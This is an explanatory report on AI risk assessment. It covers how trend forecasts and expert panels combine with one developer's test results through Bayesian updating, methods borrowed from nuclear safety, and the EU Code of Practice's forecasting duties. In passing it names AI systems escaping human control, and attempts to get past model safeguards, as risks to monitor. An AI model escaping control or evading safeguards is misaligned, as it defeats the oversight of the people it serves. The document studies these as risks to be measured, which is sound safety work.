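# Combining general AI forecasts and expert judgement with evidence about one developer's systems

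## Two kinds of evidence about AI risk

The companies that build advanced AI systems, and the governments that regulate them, try to anticipate serious harms. Much of their attention goes to AI that helps people carry out biological attacks or cyberattacks, and to AI systems that escape human control. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. An insurer can estimate both for house fires from records of past fires. No AI catastrophe has happened, so forecasters work from indirect evidence.

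General evidence about AI risk is not tied to one model or developer. It includes forecasts of how fast AI is improving across the field, databases of past incidents, and the judgements of expert panels. The term for it in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers is "model-independent information". Developer-specific evidence concerns one developer's models and practices, such as how its newest model scored on a test of hacking skill or how much of their work its engineers hand to AI.

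Whether evidence is general or developer-specific depends on what it is about, not who gathered it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) instead distinguishes between what a developer learns from its own testing and what it learns from outside testers and users. An independent laboratory's test of a company's model is external under that scheme, but it is still developer-specific evidence because it concerns that company's model.

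### What general evidence offers

A trend forecast extends a measured series into the future. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, gives several. One is for the computing power used to train the largest models, which had grown about fivefold a year and would grow roughly 3,000-fold in five more years at that pace. Another is for the time horizon of AI models, meaning the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. For software tasks at an 80% success rate, the horizon was about half an hour in the studies behind the report. It had doubled roughly every seven months for six years, or a little more than tripled each year.

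All such forecasts assume that the causes of the past trend will continue. But investment could dry up, or AI could start to speed up its own development, and Bengio and colleagues treat both as real possibilities. A smooth average can also hide sudden jumps. For example, models became sharply better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step, although one might have expected gradual improvement as the models grew.

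When there is no data series to extrapolate, researchers use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities from experts. In one common protocol, known as IDEA, each expert studies the question and gives a private estimate, the group discusses its differences, everyone estimates again, and a facilitator combines the second round of answers. Some studies also recruit superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 specialists, who reported that very few people know both AI and a field such as biosecurity well. The workshop did not resolve whether superforecasters could replace such people on a question as technical as how much a model helps with one step of a cyberattack.

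Panels can also make conditional forecasts, which give a probability on the assumption that some stated event happens. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues describe, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as far in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20% and superforecasters gave 8%. The superforecasters' figure rose to 18% on the assumption that AI systems outperform human researchers on projects lasting a month. They still thought such rapid progress unlikely, but their estimate more than doubled, so that ability is worth watching for. A developer can investigate whether its own systems have it.

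How much to trust any of these numbers depends on calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happen. Checking this requires many forecasts with known outcomes. Jackson and colleagues draw a comparison with flood insurance, where actuaries can check their models against flood records. Forecasts of AI catastrophe have no such record, and a good score on questions about elections or benchmark results is at best indirect support for them.

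Incident databases have the advantage of recording real events. Reporting is mostly voluntary, though, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that the entries may be the incidents that drew the most public attention, which are not necessarily the most probable or severe. An entry may also record an attack without any detail of what the AI contributed.

The larger gap is that none of this shows where a particular developer stands relative to the trend. If time horizons double every seven months, a company a year behind the trend has models with less than a third of the time horizon it implies, and a company a year ahead has models with more than three times that horizon. The trend also doesn't measure safeguards, which may be stronger at one company than at another.

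### What evidence from one developer offers

Most testing of individual models relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that produce a comparable score for each model. Uplift studies measure how much better people perform a task with AI than without it, typically by giving one group the model and another group only an internet search. Uplift can be negative. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex coding tasks, although software developers believed the tools were making them more productive. The tools have since changed, but the mismatch is still a reason to be cautious about staff surveys, another common form of developer-specific evidence.

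Developers compare test results with capability thresholds, which are set levels of model ability at which a developer must reassess a risk or add safeguards. Reaching a threshold does not show how much harm to expect. Harm also requires someone to want to misuse the model, choose a target and get past the target's defences, so Jackson and colleagues call capabilities sources of risk rather than risks. A high score may not even indicate useful ability. Bengio and colleagues point out that a model with 90% accuracy on a programming benchmark may still be unable to build working software.

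Tests can also understate a model's abilities. Ziosi and colleagues note that this can happen when evaluators give the model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker software tools than its eventual users will have.

Measurement noise is another problem. METR, a research group in Berkeley, California, publishes the best-known chart of time horizons. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) discusses METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model that the developer Anthropic released in February 2026. The central estimate was 12 hours, twice the previous leader's, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. To find the upper limit of a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. The apparent leap could therefore have been real acceleration or a statistical accident.

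A single result, however precise, also cannot show how fast a developer's systems are improving, so nobody can work out from it alone what the next model will do. A developer's internal records can show the rate of improvement, and they do not always agree with the public trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a November 2026 commentary on a METR investigation of Anthropic, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that anyone looking only at released models could still believe in a steady pace of progress with one jump. He thinks that belief is untenable once Anthropic's unreleased models are added to the graph. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reaches nearly the opposite view from data that OpenAI released about its own use of AI. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that AI completed at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more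 slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

These two commentaries conflict less than they seem to. Mowshowitz relies largely on a capability index, a single score estimated from a model's results on many benchmarks. Naam's figures come from a different company and cover the messier work that employees give to AI. Each set of records would have changed a forecast based only on public models, but in different directions.

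### Noticing a risk, sizing it and dating it

How much each kind of evidence contributes depends on whether one wants to identify a risk, estimate it, or predict when it will arise. Identifying a risk means noticing that it could arise at all, while estimating it means judging how probable and how severe the harm would be. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU code that deals with the most advanced models, treats these as separate duties. The last requires developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their existing models has reached.

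Developers identify many risks from general evidence, such as an incident involving a rival's product or a specialist's description of a route to harm that nobody has yet taken. A developer's own testing adds behaviour that no one had thought to list. Identifying a risk in either way does not establish how likely it is.

Estimating AI risk requires both kinds of evidence. Tests indicate what a developer's system can do, while the number of capable attackers, the state of the defences and the cost of past attacks are facts about the world outside the developer. Some researchers use expert elicitation to connect the two. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts estimate the value of each quantity in a model of an attack, assuming that attackers have an AI system of a given ability. The system's test result then determines which of those estimates to use.

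Estimating when a risk will arise requires a rate of progress, which comes from evidence about the field, and a starting point, which comes from evidence about the developer's own systems. An error in either shifts the date. Suppose a developer sets a threshold at software tasks of 32 hours and its best model manages 8. Reaching the threshold takes two doublings, or 14 months at the seven-month pace. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 hours to 66, which is almost four doublings, so the uncertainty about that model's starting point equals about 26 months of progress at the same pace.

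### Combining the two with Bayes' rule

Neither Jackson and colleagues nor Ziosi and colleagues find a settled method for combining such different kinds of evidence into one estimate. But the logic for combining them is old and uncontroversial. Bayes' rule describes how new evidence should change a probability from its earlier value, called the prior, to its updated value, called the posterior.

The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a hypothesis is true with the probability that it is false. A 10% probability means odds of 1 to 9. The other ingredient is the likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls the odds ratio rule, the calculation is a single multiplication:

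posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, an expert panel gives a 10% probability that a developer will cross some capability threshold within a year. The developer then tests its current model and gets a strong result, which is three times as likely if the threshold will be crossed as if it will not. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by three gives 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, so the posterior probability is 25%.

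Counting cases gives the same answer. If 100 developers were in this position, 10 would cross the threshold. Of those 10, 6 (60%) would get the strong result, as would 18 (20%) of the other 90. So 6 of the 24 developers with a strong result would cross, which is again one in four. A weak result has a likelihood ratio of 40% divided by 80%, or one half, so it would have lowered the odds to 1 to 18, a probability of about 5%.

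People who disagree about the prior can still agree about the evidence. Someone who began at 30% and accepted the same ratio of three would end at 56%. But the ratio is hard to estimate. Doctors know how often a diagnostic test comes out positive in sick and in healthy patients because they have tried it on many of both. No one has observed many developers approaching a threshold, so the "three" in the example would in practice be another judgement. The multiplication is also valid only if the panel had not already allowed for the test result, since otherwise the same evidence counts twice.

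Combining these two kinds of evidence often raises three problems. The first is aggregation, which means merging estimates from several people or sources into one, as someone must do before reporting that a panel "gives 10%". The second is transfer, which means applying a finding from one population, test or developer to another, such as using a field-wide trend to estimate a single company's rate of progress. The third is calibration, which means checking whether events that forecasters put at 10% happen about one time in ten.

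## Nuclear safety: industry-wide data, expert panels and one plant's record

Long before AI developers faced a similar problem, nuclear engineers worked out in detail the mathematics for combining evidence about a whole industry with evidence about one plant. They use it in probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts trace the sequences of events that could lead from an ordinary fault to melted fuel and a release of radiation, then estimate how often each sequence would occur. To do this, they need an estimate for every step. Some steps, such as a pump failing to start, have happened many times, but analysts turn to expert panels for those that have hardly ever happened, such as molten fuel breaking through the steel vessel around a reactor.

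### Adding one plant's record to the industry's

Even for pumps, a single plant rarely has enough failures to give a reliable rate. In *Data Specialization for Plant Specific Risk Studies*, Apostolakis, Kaplan and colleagues (1980) derived generic distributions for component failure rates from published information. They used these as priors and updated them with each plant's own data. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (NUREG/CR-6823, 2003) teaches the same approach.

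Suppose that failures of some kind occur independently of one another, at a constant average rate of λ per year. The number of failures in T years then follows a Poisson distribution. As a function of λ, the probability of seeing x failures is proportional to

λ^x × e^(−λT)

The analyst does not know λ, but the industry's experience makes some values more plausible than others. A gamma distribution is a convenient way to express this. It has two parameters, a and b, and its density is proportional to

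λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ)

The mean of this distribution is *a*/*b*, and the prior carries about as much information as a record of *a* failures in *b* years.

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the plant's record. The powers of λ add, and so do the exponents:

λ^(a+x−1) × e^(−(b+T)λ)

This is another gamma distribution, with a + x in place of a and b + T in place of b. Updating therefore means adding the plant's failures to a and its years of operation to b:

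posterior mean = (a + x) / (b + T)

For example, an industry prior with a = 0.5 and b = 50 years has a mean of 0.01 failures a year. The handbook offers a = 0.5 as a default for analysts who trust an industry's average rate but know little else about it. If a plant has had 2 failures in 20 years, a raw rate of 0.1 a year, the posterior mean is 2.5/70, or about 0.036 a year. That is more than three times the industry average but only slightly more than a third of the plant's raw rate.

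Rearranging the formula shows that the posterior mean is a weighted average:

posterior mean = [b / (b + T)] × industry mean + [T / (b + T)] × plant's raw rate

Here the industry mean has a weight of 50/70, or 71%, and the plant's own rate has a weight of 29%. The weights depend only on the length of the plant's record compared with b, not on the number of failures. After 200 years with 20 failures, the raw rate would still be 0.1, but the plant's record would have a weight of 80% and the posterior mean would be 0.082.

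The value of b depends on how much plants differ. The variance of a gamma distribution is a/b², so b equals the mean divided by the variance. If all plants have nearly the same failure rate, the variance is small, b is large, and a bad record at one plant is probably bad luck. With a = 5 and b = 500, the industry mean is still 0.01, but the plant's two failures raise the estimate only to 7/520, or 0.013. If plants differ widely, b is small and the industry average is a poor guide to any one plant. With a = 0.05 and b = 5, the same two failures raise the estimate to 0.082.

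The formula also gives a sensible estimate for a plant with no failures in 20 years. With the original prior, the estimate is 0.5/70, or about 0.007 failures a year, whereas the raw rate would be zero.

A posterior mean can make the result look more precise than it is. In the main example, the 90% interval for the plant's failure rate runs from about 0.008 to 0.079 a year, a factor of almost ten. The prior implies that only about 3% of plants would have two or more failures in 20 years. With a result this unusual, an analyst should check whether the plant is like the others before averaging it with them.

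### Estimating how much plants differ

The example took a and b as given, but someone has to estimate them. In *On a Two-Stage Bayesian Procedure for Determining Failure Rates from Experiential Data*, Kaplan (1983) used Bayes' theorem twice, first to develop a generic distribution and then to adapt it to the specific machine.

Bunea, Charitos and colleagues (2003), in *Two-stage Bayesian models*, checked the software behind ZEDB, a German database of failures at nuclear facilities. One of their data sets covers 12 plants, each observed for 24,000 hours. Five plants had no failures, two had one, three had two, one had three and one had seven, for a total of 18, or 1.5 per plant on average.

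If all 12 plants had the same underlying rate, their counts would vary by chance alone. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so the variance here would be about 1.5. The actual variance is 4.1. The excess of 2.6 is a rough estimate of how much the plants' true rates differ, and it implies a gamma prior with a = 0.87 and b = 0.58, counting time in periods of 24,000 hours. The estimate for the plant with seven failures is then 7.87/1.58, or 5.0 failures per period, and the estimate for each plant with none is 0.55. If the counts had varied no more than chance predicts, the estimated spread between plants would have been zero, and every plant's estimate would have been the industry average.

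This shortcut has two faults. It treats a and b as known exactly, although 12 plants are a small sample. It also uses the worst plant's record twice, once to help set the prior and again to update it. Bunea and colleagues criticise Vaurio's 1987 one-stage method, which also fits the prior to data from the population of plants, for the same double use of data. Vaurio's method does not work if no plant has had a failure or if there are only two plants.

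The full two-stage model avoids both faults. It starts with a further distribution, the hyperprior, over the possible values of a and b. Writing q for one such pair of values, x₀ for the record of the plant of interest and x₁ to xₙ for the records of the others, the posterior for the plant's failure rate λ₀ is

P(λ₀ | all records) ∝ ∫ P(x₀ | λ₀) × P(λ₀ | q) × P(x₁ | q) × … × P(xₙ | q) × P(q) dq

Read from right to left, the integral starts with the hyperprior probability of each pair q, which rises or falls according to how well q accounts for the other plants' records. The plant's own record then updates the prior that q implies. The integral averages the results over all values of q, giving more weight to those that fit the other plants better. To cover all 12 plants, an analyst would repeat the calculation with each in turn as the plant of interest.

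The formula assumes that, once q is known, the rate at one plant gives no further information about the rate at another, and that a plant's failures depend only on its own rate. These independence assumptions treat the plants as comparable, as if each plant's rate were drawn at random from the same distribution. An analyst who knows in advance that some plants use an older pump design should allow for that difference. Otherwise the model will pull the estimate for a plant with a truly high failure rate down towards the average of better plants.

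When the population is small, the answer also depends partly on the hyperprior. Longer records give a more precise estimate of each plant's rate without adding plants to the population. Bunea and colleagues conclude that with about ten plants, the effect of the hyperprior never disappears, however long the plants are observed.

To show how much this can matter, they used a lognormal distribution instead of the gamma, as Kaplan had, and tried several hyperpriors meant to add as little information as possible. The two that follow the method they consider sound gave median failure rates that differed by about 7% for the set with 12 plants and 18 failures. For a set with six plants and four failures, one median was about 60% higher than the other. The gamma version can be even less stable. No finite range of a and b contains most of the probability, so the analyst has to choose where to cut the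 range off, and earlier work by Cooke and others found that different cut-offs could change the median and the 95th percentile by a factor of five.

*Predicting low-probability/high-consequence events* extends the procedure to rarer events and more varied evidence, pooling as many as five types of data. As an example, it estimates the chance that a hypothetical large dam fails, partly from an analysis of possible sequences of events and partly from the history of dam failures in the United States. But the method still relies on the history of real failures to show how much dams differ.

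### Expert panels for events without a record

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's best-known use of expert panels is NUREG-1150, a study of severe accidents at five American plants, published in final form in 1990. The study required estimates of quantities that no operating record contained, such as how far the pressure inside a containment building would rise if molten fuel broke through the reactor vessel, and at what pressure the building would fail. Computer models and small experiments provided some evidence about these quantities but left them uncertain.

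Reviewers had criticised the way an early draft handled expert judgement, so the study's analysts adopted a more formal procedure. They selected the questions that contributed most to the uncertainty about risk and recruited panels from national laboratories, universities, consultancies and industry. At a first meeting, the experts were trained to express uncertainty as probabilities and heard the available evidence on each question. They then had time to do their own analyses, and each could break a question into parts differently.

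The panels later met again to present and discuss their work. After the discussion, each expert gave a probability distribution in a separate session with a specialist in elicitation. This differs from the IDEA protocol, in which experts also record an estimate before the discussion. The analysts did not ask the experts to agree, and averaged their distributions with equal weights. The experts could check the record of what they had said.

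Analysts then fed the averaged distributions into the models of each plant. A computer drew a value for each uncertain quantity, calculated the risk, and repeated this many times with different draws. The output was a range of possible risks for each plant, and disagreement among the experts made the range wider. Each plant's results combined general knowledge of how steel, concrete and molten fuel behave with the design of that plant.

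Averaging experts' whole distributions can give a very different result from averaging their limits. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 1 and 2, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 9 and 10. Averaging their lower limits and their upper limits gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts think very unlikely. Averaging the distributions gives a range from about 1 to about 10. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, tested averaging the limits, under the name "harmonic weighting", on 33 expert studies in which researchers knew the answers to some of the questions. In 18 of the 33, the answers fell outside the merged ranges so often, or in such a lopsided way, that a standard statistical test would reject the merged forecast as inaccurate.

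### Merging several probabilities into one

When each expert gives a single probability, there are several simple ways to combine them. Suppose three experts put the chance of an accident at 1%, 5% and 30%.

The median is the middle estimate, 5%. The linear average is 36% divided by three, or 12%. For the geometric mean of odds, we convert the three probabilities to odds of 1/99, 5/95 and 30/70, multiply them and take the cube root. This gives odds of 0.061, which is a probability of about 5.8%.

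After pooling experts' estimates, analysts can extremize the result by moving the pooled probability further from 50%, usually by raising the odds to a power greater than 1. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017), a review of expert judgement in safety analysis, describes two reasons for doing this, both from Baron and colleagues (2014). First, an estimate close to 0% has little room to err downwards, so random errors tend to push it towards 50%. Second, experts give less extreme answers to allow for their own ignorance, but if each knows something that the others do not, the group has reason to be more confident than its members.

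One extreme answer changes the results of some rules much more than others. In the second column of results below, the most optimistic expert says 0.01% instead of 1%.

| Pooling rule | 1%, 5% and 30% | 0.01%, 5% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Linear average | 12% | 11.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.8% | 1.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized with a power of 1.5 | 1.5% | 0.15% |

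The linear average depends mostly on the highest estimate, which makes sense if one of the three experts has the right model of the accident and nobody knows which. The geometric mean of odds suits cases where all three are making noisy estimates of the same thing and their errors are multiples, such as three times too high or too low. But a single expert who answers 0% brings the result to zero. Extremizing is risky for rare disasters because it lowers an already low estimate, and there are no past disasters from which to learn the right power.

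The choice of averaging rule also matters when new evidence about one plant or one developer arrives after a panel has reported. Suppose a test result has a likelihood ratio of three. Tripling the odds of the linear average raises it from 12% to 29%. If the experts update separately, they reach 2.9%, 13.6% and 56%, which average 24%. The two answers differ because the test result is also evidence about the experts. It makes the most worried one more credible, and averaging with equal weights ignores that. The geometric mean of odds gives 15.5% whether the update comes before or after averaging.

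There is strong evidence that some kind of pooling helps. Rae and Alexander attribute the benefit to what Larrick and Soll call bracketing, where forecasts fall on both sides of the true value. If the true value is 10 and two forecasters say 6 and 16, their errors are 4 and 6, or 5 on average, but the mean of their forecasts is 11, an error of only 1. If both are too high, at 12 and 16, the mean is off by 4, the same as their average error. So averaging never gives a larger error than picking one forecaster at random would give on average. But it cannot remove an error that everyone shares, and nobody knows beforehand whether there is one.

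It is harder to show that a complicated rule for combining opinions beats a simple one. Rae and Alexander cite Clemen's 1989 review of two decades of research, which found that an equally weighted average was often the best method. They also looked for, but did not find, evidence that more elaborate ways of processing expert opinions, such as neural networks and fuzzy logic, make forecasts of risk more accurate.

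### Giving more weight to better experts

An equal average gives the same influence to a careful expert and a reckless one. Roger Cooke's classical model, published in 1991, is designed to distinguish them. Alongside the questions of interest, experts answer seed questions, whose answers they do not know but the researchers know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, and for a perfectly calibrated expert the true answers would fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time in the long run.

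The calibration score measures how well the expert's results fit that pattern. If there are N seed questions, pᵢ stands for the expected share in each interval and sᵢ for the actual share, the model computes

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

For a well-calibrated expert and a large enough N, this quantity follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would do at least this badly by chance.

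For example, two experts each answer ten seed questions. Three of the true values fall below the first expert's 5th percentile, two fall in each of the middle intervals, and three fall above the 95th percentile. This expert's ranges are much too narrow, and the calibration score is about 0.002. For the second expert, one true value falls below the 5th percentile, four and five fall in the middle intervals, and none fall above the 95th. This is close to the ideal split, and the score is about 0.68.

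An expert could be well calibrated by giving very wide ranges for everything, so the model also has an information score, which is higher when an expert's distributions are more concentrated. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight, and the analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the merged forecast the best combined score on the seed questions. Calibration affects the weights more than information does because it varies much more between experts. In the example, the second expert's calibration score is almost 400 times the first's. Cooke designed the weights so that, over many questions, experts do best by stating what they really believe.

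The first evidence for the model strongly favours performance weights, but both sets of scores come from using the same seed questions to set the weights and grade the result. That gives performance weights an unfair advantage, much like marking students on the questions they used for practice. In a table that Cooke reproduces from earlier work with Goossens, performance weights have a higher combined score than equal weights in all 21 studies with comparable figures, although in one the difference is tiny. Lin and Cheng recalculated the scores for the same studies. Their results often differ a great deal from the published ones, but performance weights still scored higher in 19 of the 21.

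Cross-validation removes this advantage by setting the weights with some of the seed questions and testing them on the rest. Cooke reports two such cases in detail. In a study with 15 seed questions, performance weights did better, with a combined score of 0.072 against 0.046 for equal weights. In a study of Mount Vesuvius, equal weights did better, with 0.380 against 0.231. In both cases, performance weights produced narrower distributions but had a little over half the calibration score of equal weights.

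Colson and Cooke's main 2017 article, which this material accompanies, covers 33 studies. When 80% of the seed questions were used to set the weights and the other 20% to test them, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur about once in a thousand times. But equal weights again tended to be better calibrated, and performance weights won overall because their distributions were more concentrated. That concentration has a drawback when forecasting a disaster, since a range that is too narrow may leave out the worst outcomes.

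Earlier cross-validations are also disputed on technical grounds. Cooke points out that only one of three outside teams, Eggstaff and colleagues, had checked its code against the standard software for his method. He found that another team's code, by Flandoli and colleagues, chose the cut-off incorrectly. That code had favoured performance weights, the approach Cooke defends, in both of the cases above, while the checked code favoured equal weights for Vesuvius.

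Bolger and Rowe raise a more basic objection, summarised by Rae and Alexander, that seed questions mostly test skill at expressing uncertainty. Someone who knows little about a subject, and knows this, could outscore an overconfident leading specialist, and they argue that nothing guarantees this advantage carries over to the real question. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to measure calibration, and that there is no reason to think good calibration on the seed questions would vanish on the others. The studies cannot settle this, because they compare performance on one set of seed questions with performance on another.

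### Why experts may not know the risk of an accident

Rae and Alexander doubt that expertise helps much with such questions. They consider three advantages an expert might have: access to information others lack, an understanding of the causes, and a general talent for forecasting.

In their view, private information is of little use in estimating the risk of major accidents because there are too few past cases to learn from. Experts also get no feedback on their estimates, so experience does not build skill. Even in good conditions, experts' advantage can be small. In one study, insurance underwriters did only slightly better than laypeople at judging risks of death of a kind they dealt with at work. Other research found that experts gave narrower ranges than laypeople without being more accurate.

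A talent for forecasting is easier to demonstrate, as superforecasters have shown. But the questions in the tournament that identified them were mostly about politics and current affairs, so Rae and Alexander could not rule out that the winners won because they knew more about the news.

They rate the remaining advantage, an understanding of causes, more highly. An engineer who knows how a structure carries its load can predict what will happen if one beam fails. Such predictions work best when a few physical laws govern the outcome, and worst when it is unclear what the analysis should include. By that standard, the NUREG-1150 panels could estimate the strength of a containment building more reliably than anyone could estimate the overall chance of a disaster. Dividing a large question into smaller ones can therefore help, although the division may leave out a route to an accident.

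They conclude that experts should mainly describe how an accident could happen and how sure they are, and that nobody should treat their numbers as measurements of risk. This goes further than their evidence requires. A regulator deciding whether a plant needs another safety system has to judge whether the risk is large enough to justify the cost, with or without a number from the experts. But they are right that an elaborate procedure can make people trust an estimate more without making it more accurate. Their review also supports using panels in a modest way, treating a wide spread of answers as a reason to distrust the average.

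### What AI risk assessment lacks

The nuclear methods rely on many repeated observations. The United States has more than 90 reactors, most of them decades old, and staff at each one regularly test many similar pumps and valves and record any failures. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and it is far from clear that they are similar enough to treat as one population. Even if they were, the German data show that the hyperprior would still influence the answer with so few companies.

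Their records are also short. ChatGPT, which brought AI chatbots into wide use, appeared in late 2022. With the industry prior from the first example, four years without an accident would lower the estimated rate only from 0.01 to 0.0093 a year. The record is even weaker evidence than this suggests, because the Poisson model assumes a constant rate. That assumption is reasonable for a pump that changes little over 20 years, but AI developers replace their models every few months with more capable ones.

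There are also no AI catastrophes on record from which to measure how the risk varies between developers, so the industry prior itself has to come from judgement. The gamma-Poisson update could still work for less serious events that happen often and that a developer counts consistently, such as successful attempts to get past a model's safeguards. Estimating the risk of catastrophe from those events would require a further judgement about how often they lead to one.

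Expert panels can fill such gaps in nuclear safety partly because engineers design reactors from known physical principles. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI developers have no comparable blueprint. A model's internal structure comes from fitting billions or trillions of numbers to data, and researchers can so far explain only a little of how it produces its behaviour. A panel of AI experts therefore has less of the causal knowledge that Rae and Alexander consider the best reason to consult experts. Anyone who pools forecasts from several AI developers must also choose among the same merging rules.

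## The EU Code of Practice: what signatories agree to combine

In the European Union, combining general and developer-specific evidence has become part of complying with the law. The AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", which broadly means a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The companies must assess and mitigate systemic risks, but the Act is vague about how.

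A code of practice drafted by independent experts supplies the detail. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing is voluntary, and signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 and lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Another company, xAI, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

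The Act's duties for these models took effect in August 2025. The Commission's AI Office, which oversees the models, gained the power to enforce those duties a year later, as Christoph notes in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage* (2026). Fines under the Act can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### From a list of risks to a decision

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out its rules on evidence in numbered measures. Measure 2.1 requires the developer to list the risks that its model could pose, considering general evidence, what it knows about its own and similar models, and relevant information from bodies such as the AI Office. The list must always include four risks: large-scale cyberattacks; attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear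 materials; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. New evidence can add other risks to the list, but the developer must keep these four even if the evidence about them is reassuring.

Under recital (g), one of the principles at the start of the chapter, developers should take account of "the extrapolation of current adoption rates and research and development trajectories" in this first step, when they identify risks. A developer should therefore consider a risk even if today's models are too weak to cause it, provided the trend suggests that their successors will be strong enough.

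Measure 3.1 requires developers to gather general evidence and gives eight examples of how to do it. They include expert panels, reviews of past incidents, surveys of people the models may affect, and forecasts of trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. Since these are only examples, a developer could comply without commissioning a forecast or a panel, as long as its research was broad and deep enough for the risk. The Code also counts reviews of training data as model-independent information, although a review of one model's training data is evidence about that model.

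Developers must then test the model under Measure 3.2, using general evidence to inform the design of the tests. For example, if incident reports showed that criminals mostly used AI to find flaws in old hospital software, puzzles from hacking competitions would make a poor test. Designing tests this way makes the results more relevant but less independent of the experts' beliefs. If experts have overlooked a route to harm, a test built around their scenarios will probably miss it too. The measure also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which partly guards against this.

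Measures 3.3 and 3.4 require the developer to combine all this evidence. The developer models how each risk could lead to harm, then estimates the probability and severity of that harm. The estimate can be a probability distribution or a label such as "moderate". Labels can hide the effect of new evidence. If test results triple an estimated probability from 2% to 6%, a developer could still call both figures "unlikely". The Code requires "state-of-the-art" methods for both measures, but this gives developers little direction because the field has no settled method for combining such evidence, as Ziosi and colleagues found.

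The developer decides whether a risk is acceptable using risk tiers it has defined itself. Measure 4.1 requires these tiers to be measurable, to be based on what models can do, and to include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The developer must also allow a safety margin for uncertainty. The chapter's examples of what the margin should cover include later improvements in a model's capabilities, tests that fail to bring out its full ability, and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments".

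That last example makes calibration part of the Code. Suppose a developer had judged ten earlier models incapable of helping a novice make a weapon, and outside testers later showed that two of those judgements were wrong. Its next assessment would need a wider margin than if they had found no errors. A developer that has never checked its old assessments has no such record to justify a narrow margin.

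Measure 3.5 requires developers to keep collecting evidence after release, by methods such as user feedback, rewards for reporting flaws, and privacy-protecting analysis of usage logs. In most cases they must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that in July 2026 the AI Office explained to signatories how data on real use could supplement pre-release tests. Measure 3.5 also requires developers to use their "best efforts" to gather information for forecasting when their models will become more dangerous.

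### The duty to forecast the next risk tier

Every signatory must write a framework describing how it manages systemic risk. Under Measure 1.1, point (2)(c), the framework must include an estimate, for each risk that has tiers, of when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. If a developer's best models are at tier 2 for cyberattacks and tier 1 for biological weapons, it must estimate when it will reach tier 3 for cyberattacks and tier 2 for biological weapons. The wording refers to having such a model, whether or not the developer releases it.

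Under the Code, the developer may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It may also draw on "aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers", but does not have to.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a fictional company, includes a section for these timelines. It also shows how precisely a tier can be defined. In one version, a model reaches the cyber tier when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A developer whose best model can manage two-hour challenges is two doublings away. If the field's trend implies five to nine months per doubling, the forecast is that the developer will reach the tier in 10 to 18 months.

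Now suppose that the developer's own last three doublings took four months each. At that rate, it would reach the tier in eight months, which is outside the range. The Code leaves the developer to decide how much weight to give its own three observations against the field's longer record. The nuclear engineers' weighted average would suggest a weight, but only if someone knew how much rates of progress differ between companies.

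Even a date range can be hard to interpret if the developer doesn't attach a probability to it. Suppose a developer's framework gives a range of 12 to 24 months for reaching a tier, and the developer reaches it after 10. If the developer meant a 90% range, with equal chances of being early or late, there was only a 5% chance of reaching the tier before 12 months, and the forecast looks poor. If the developer meant a 50% range, that chance was 25%, and the early arrival is unremarkable.

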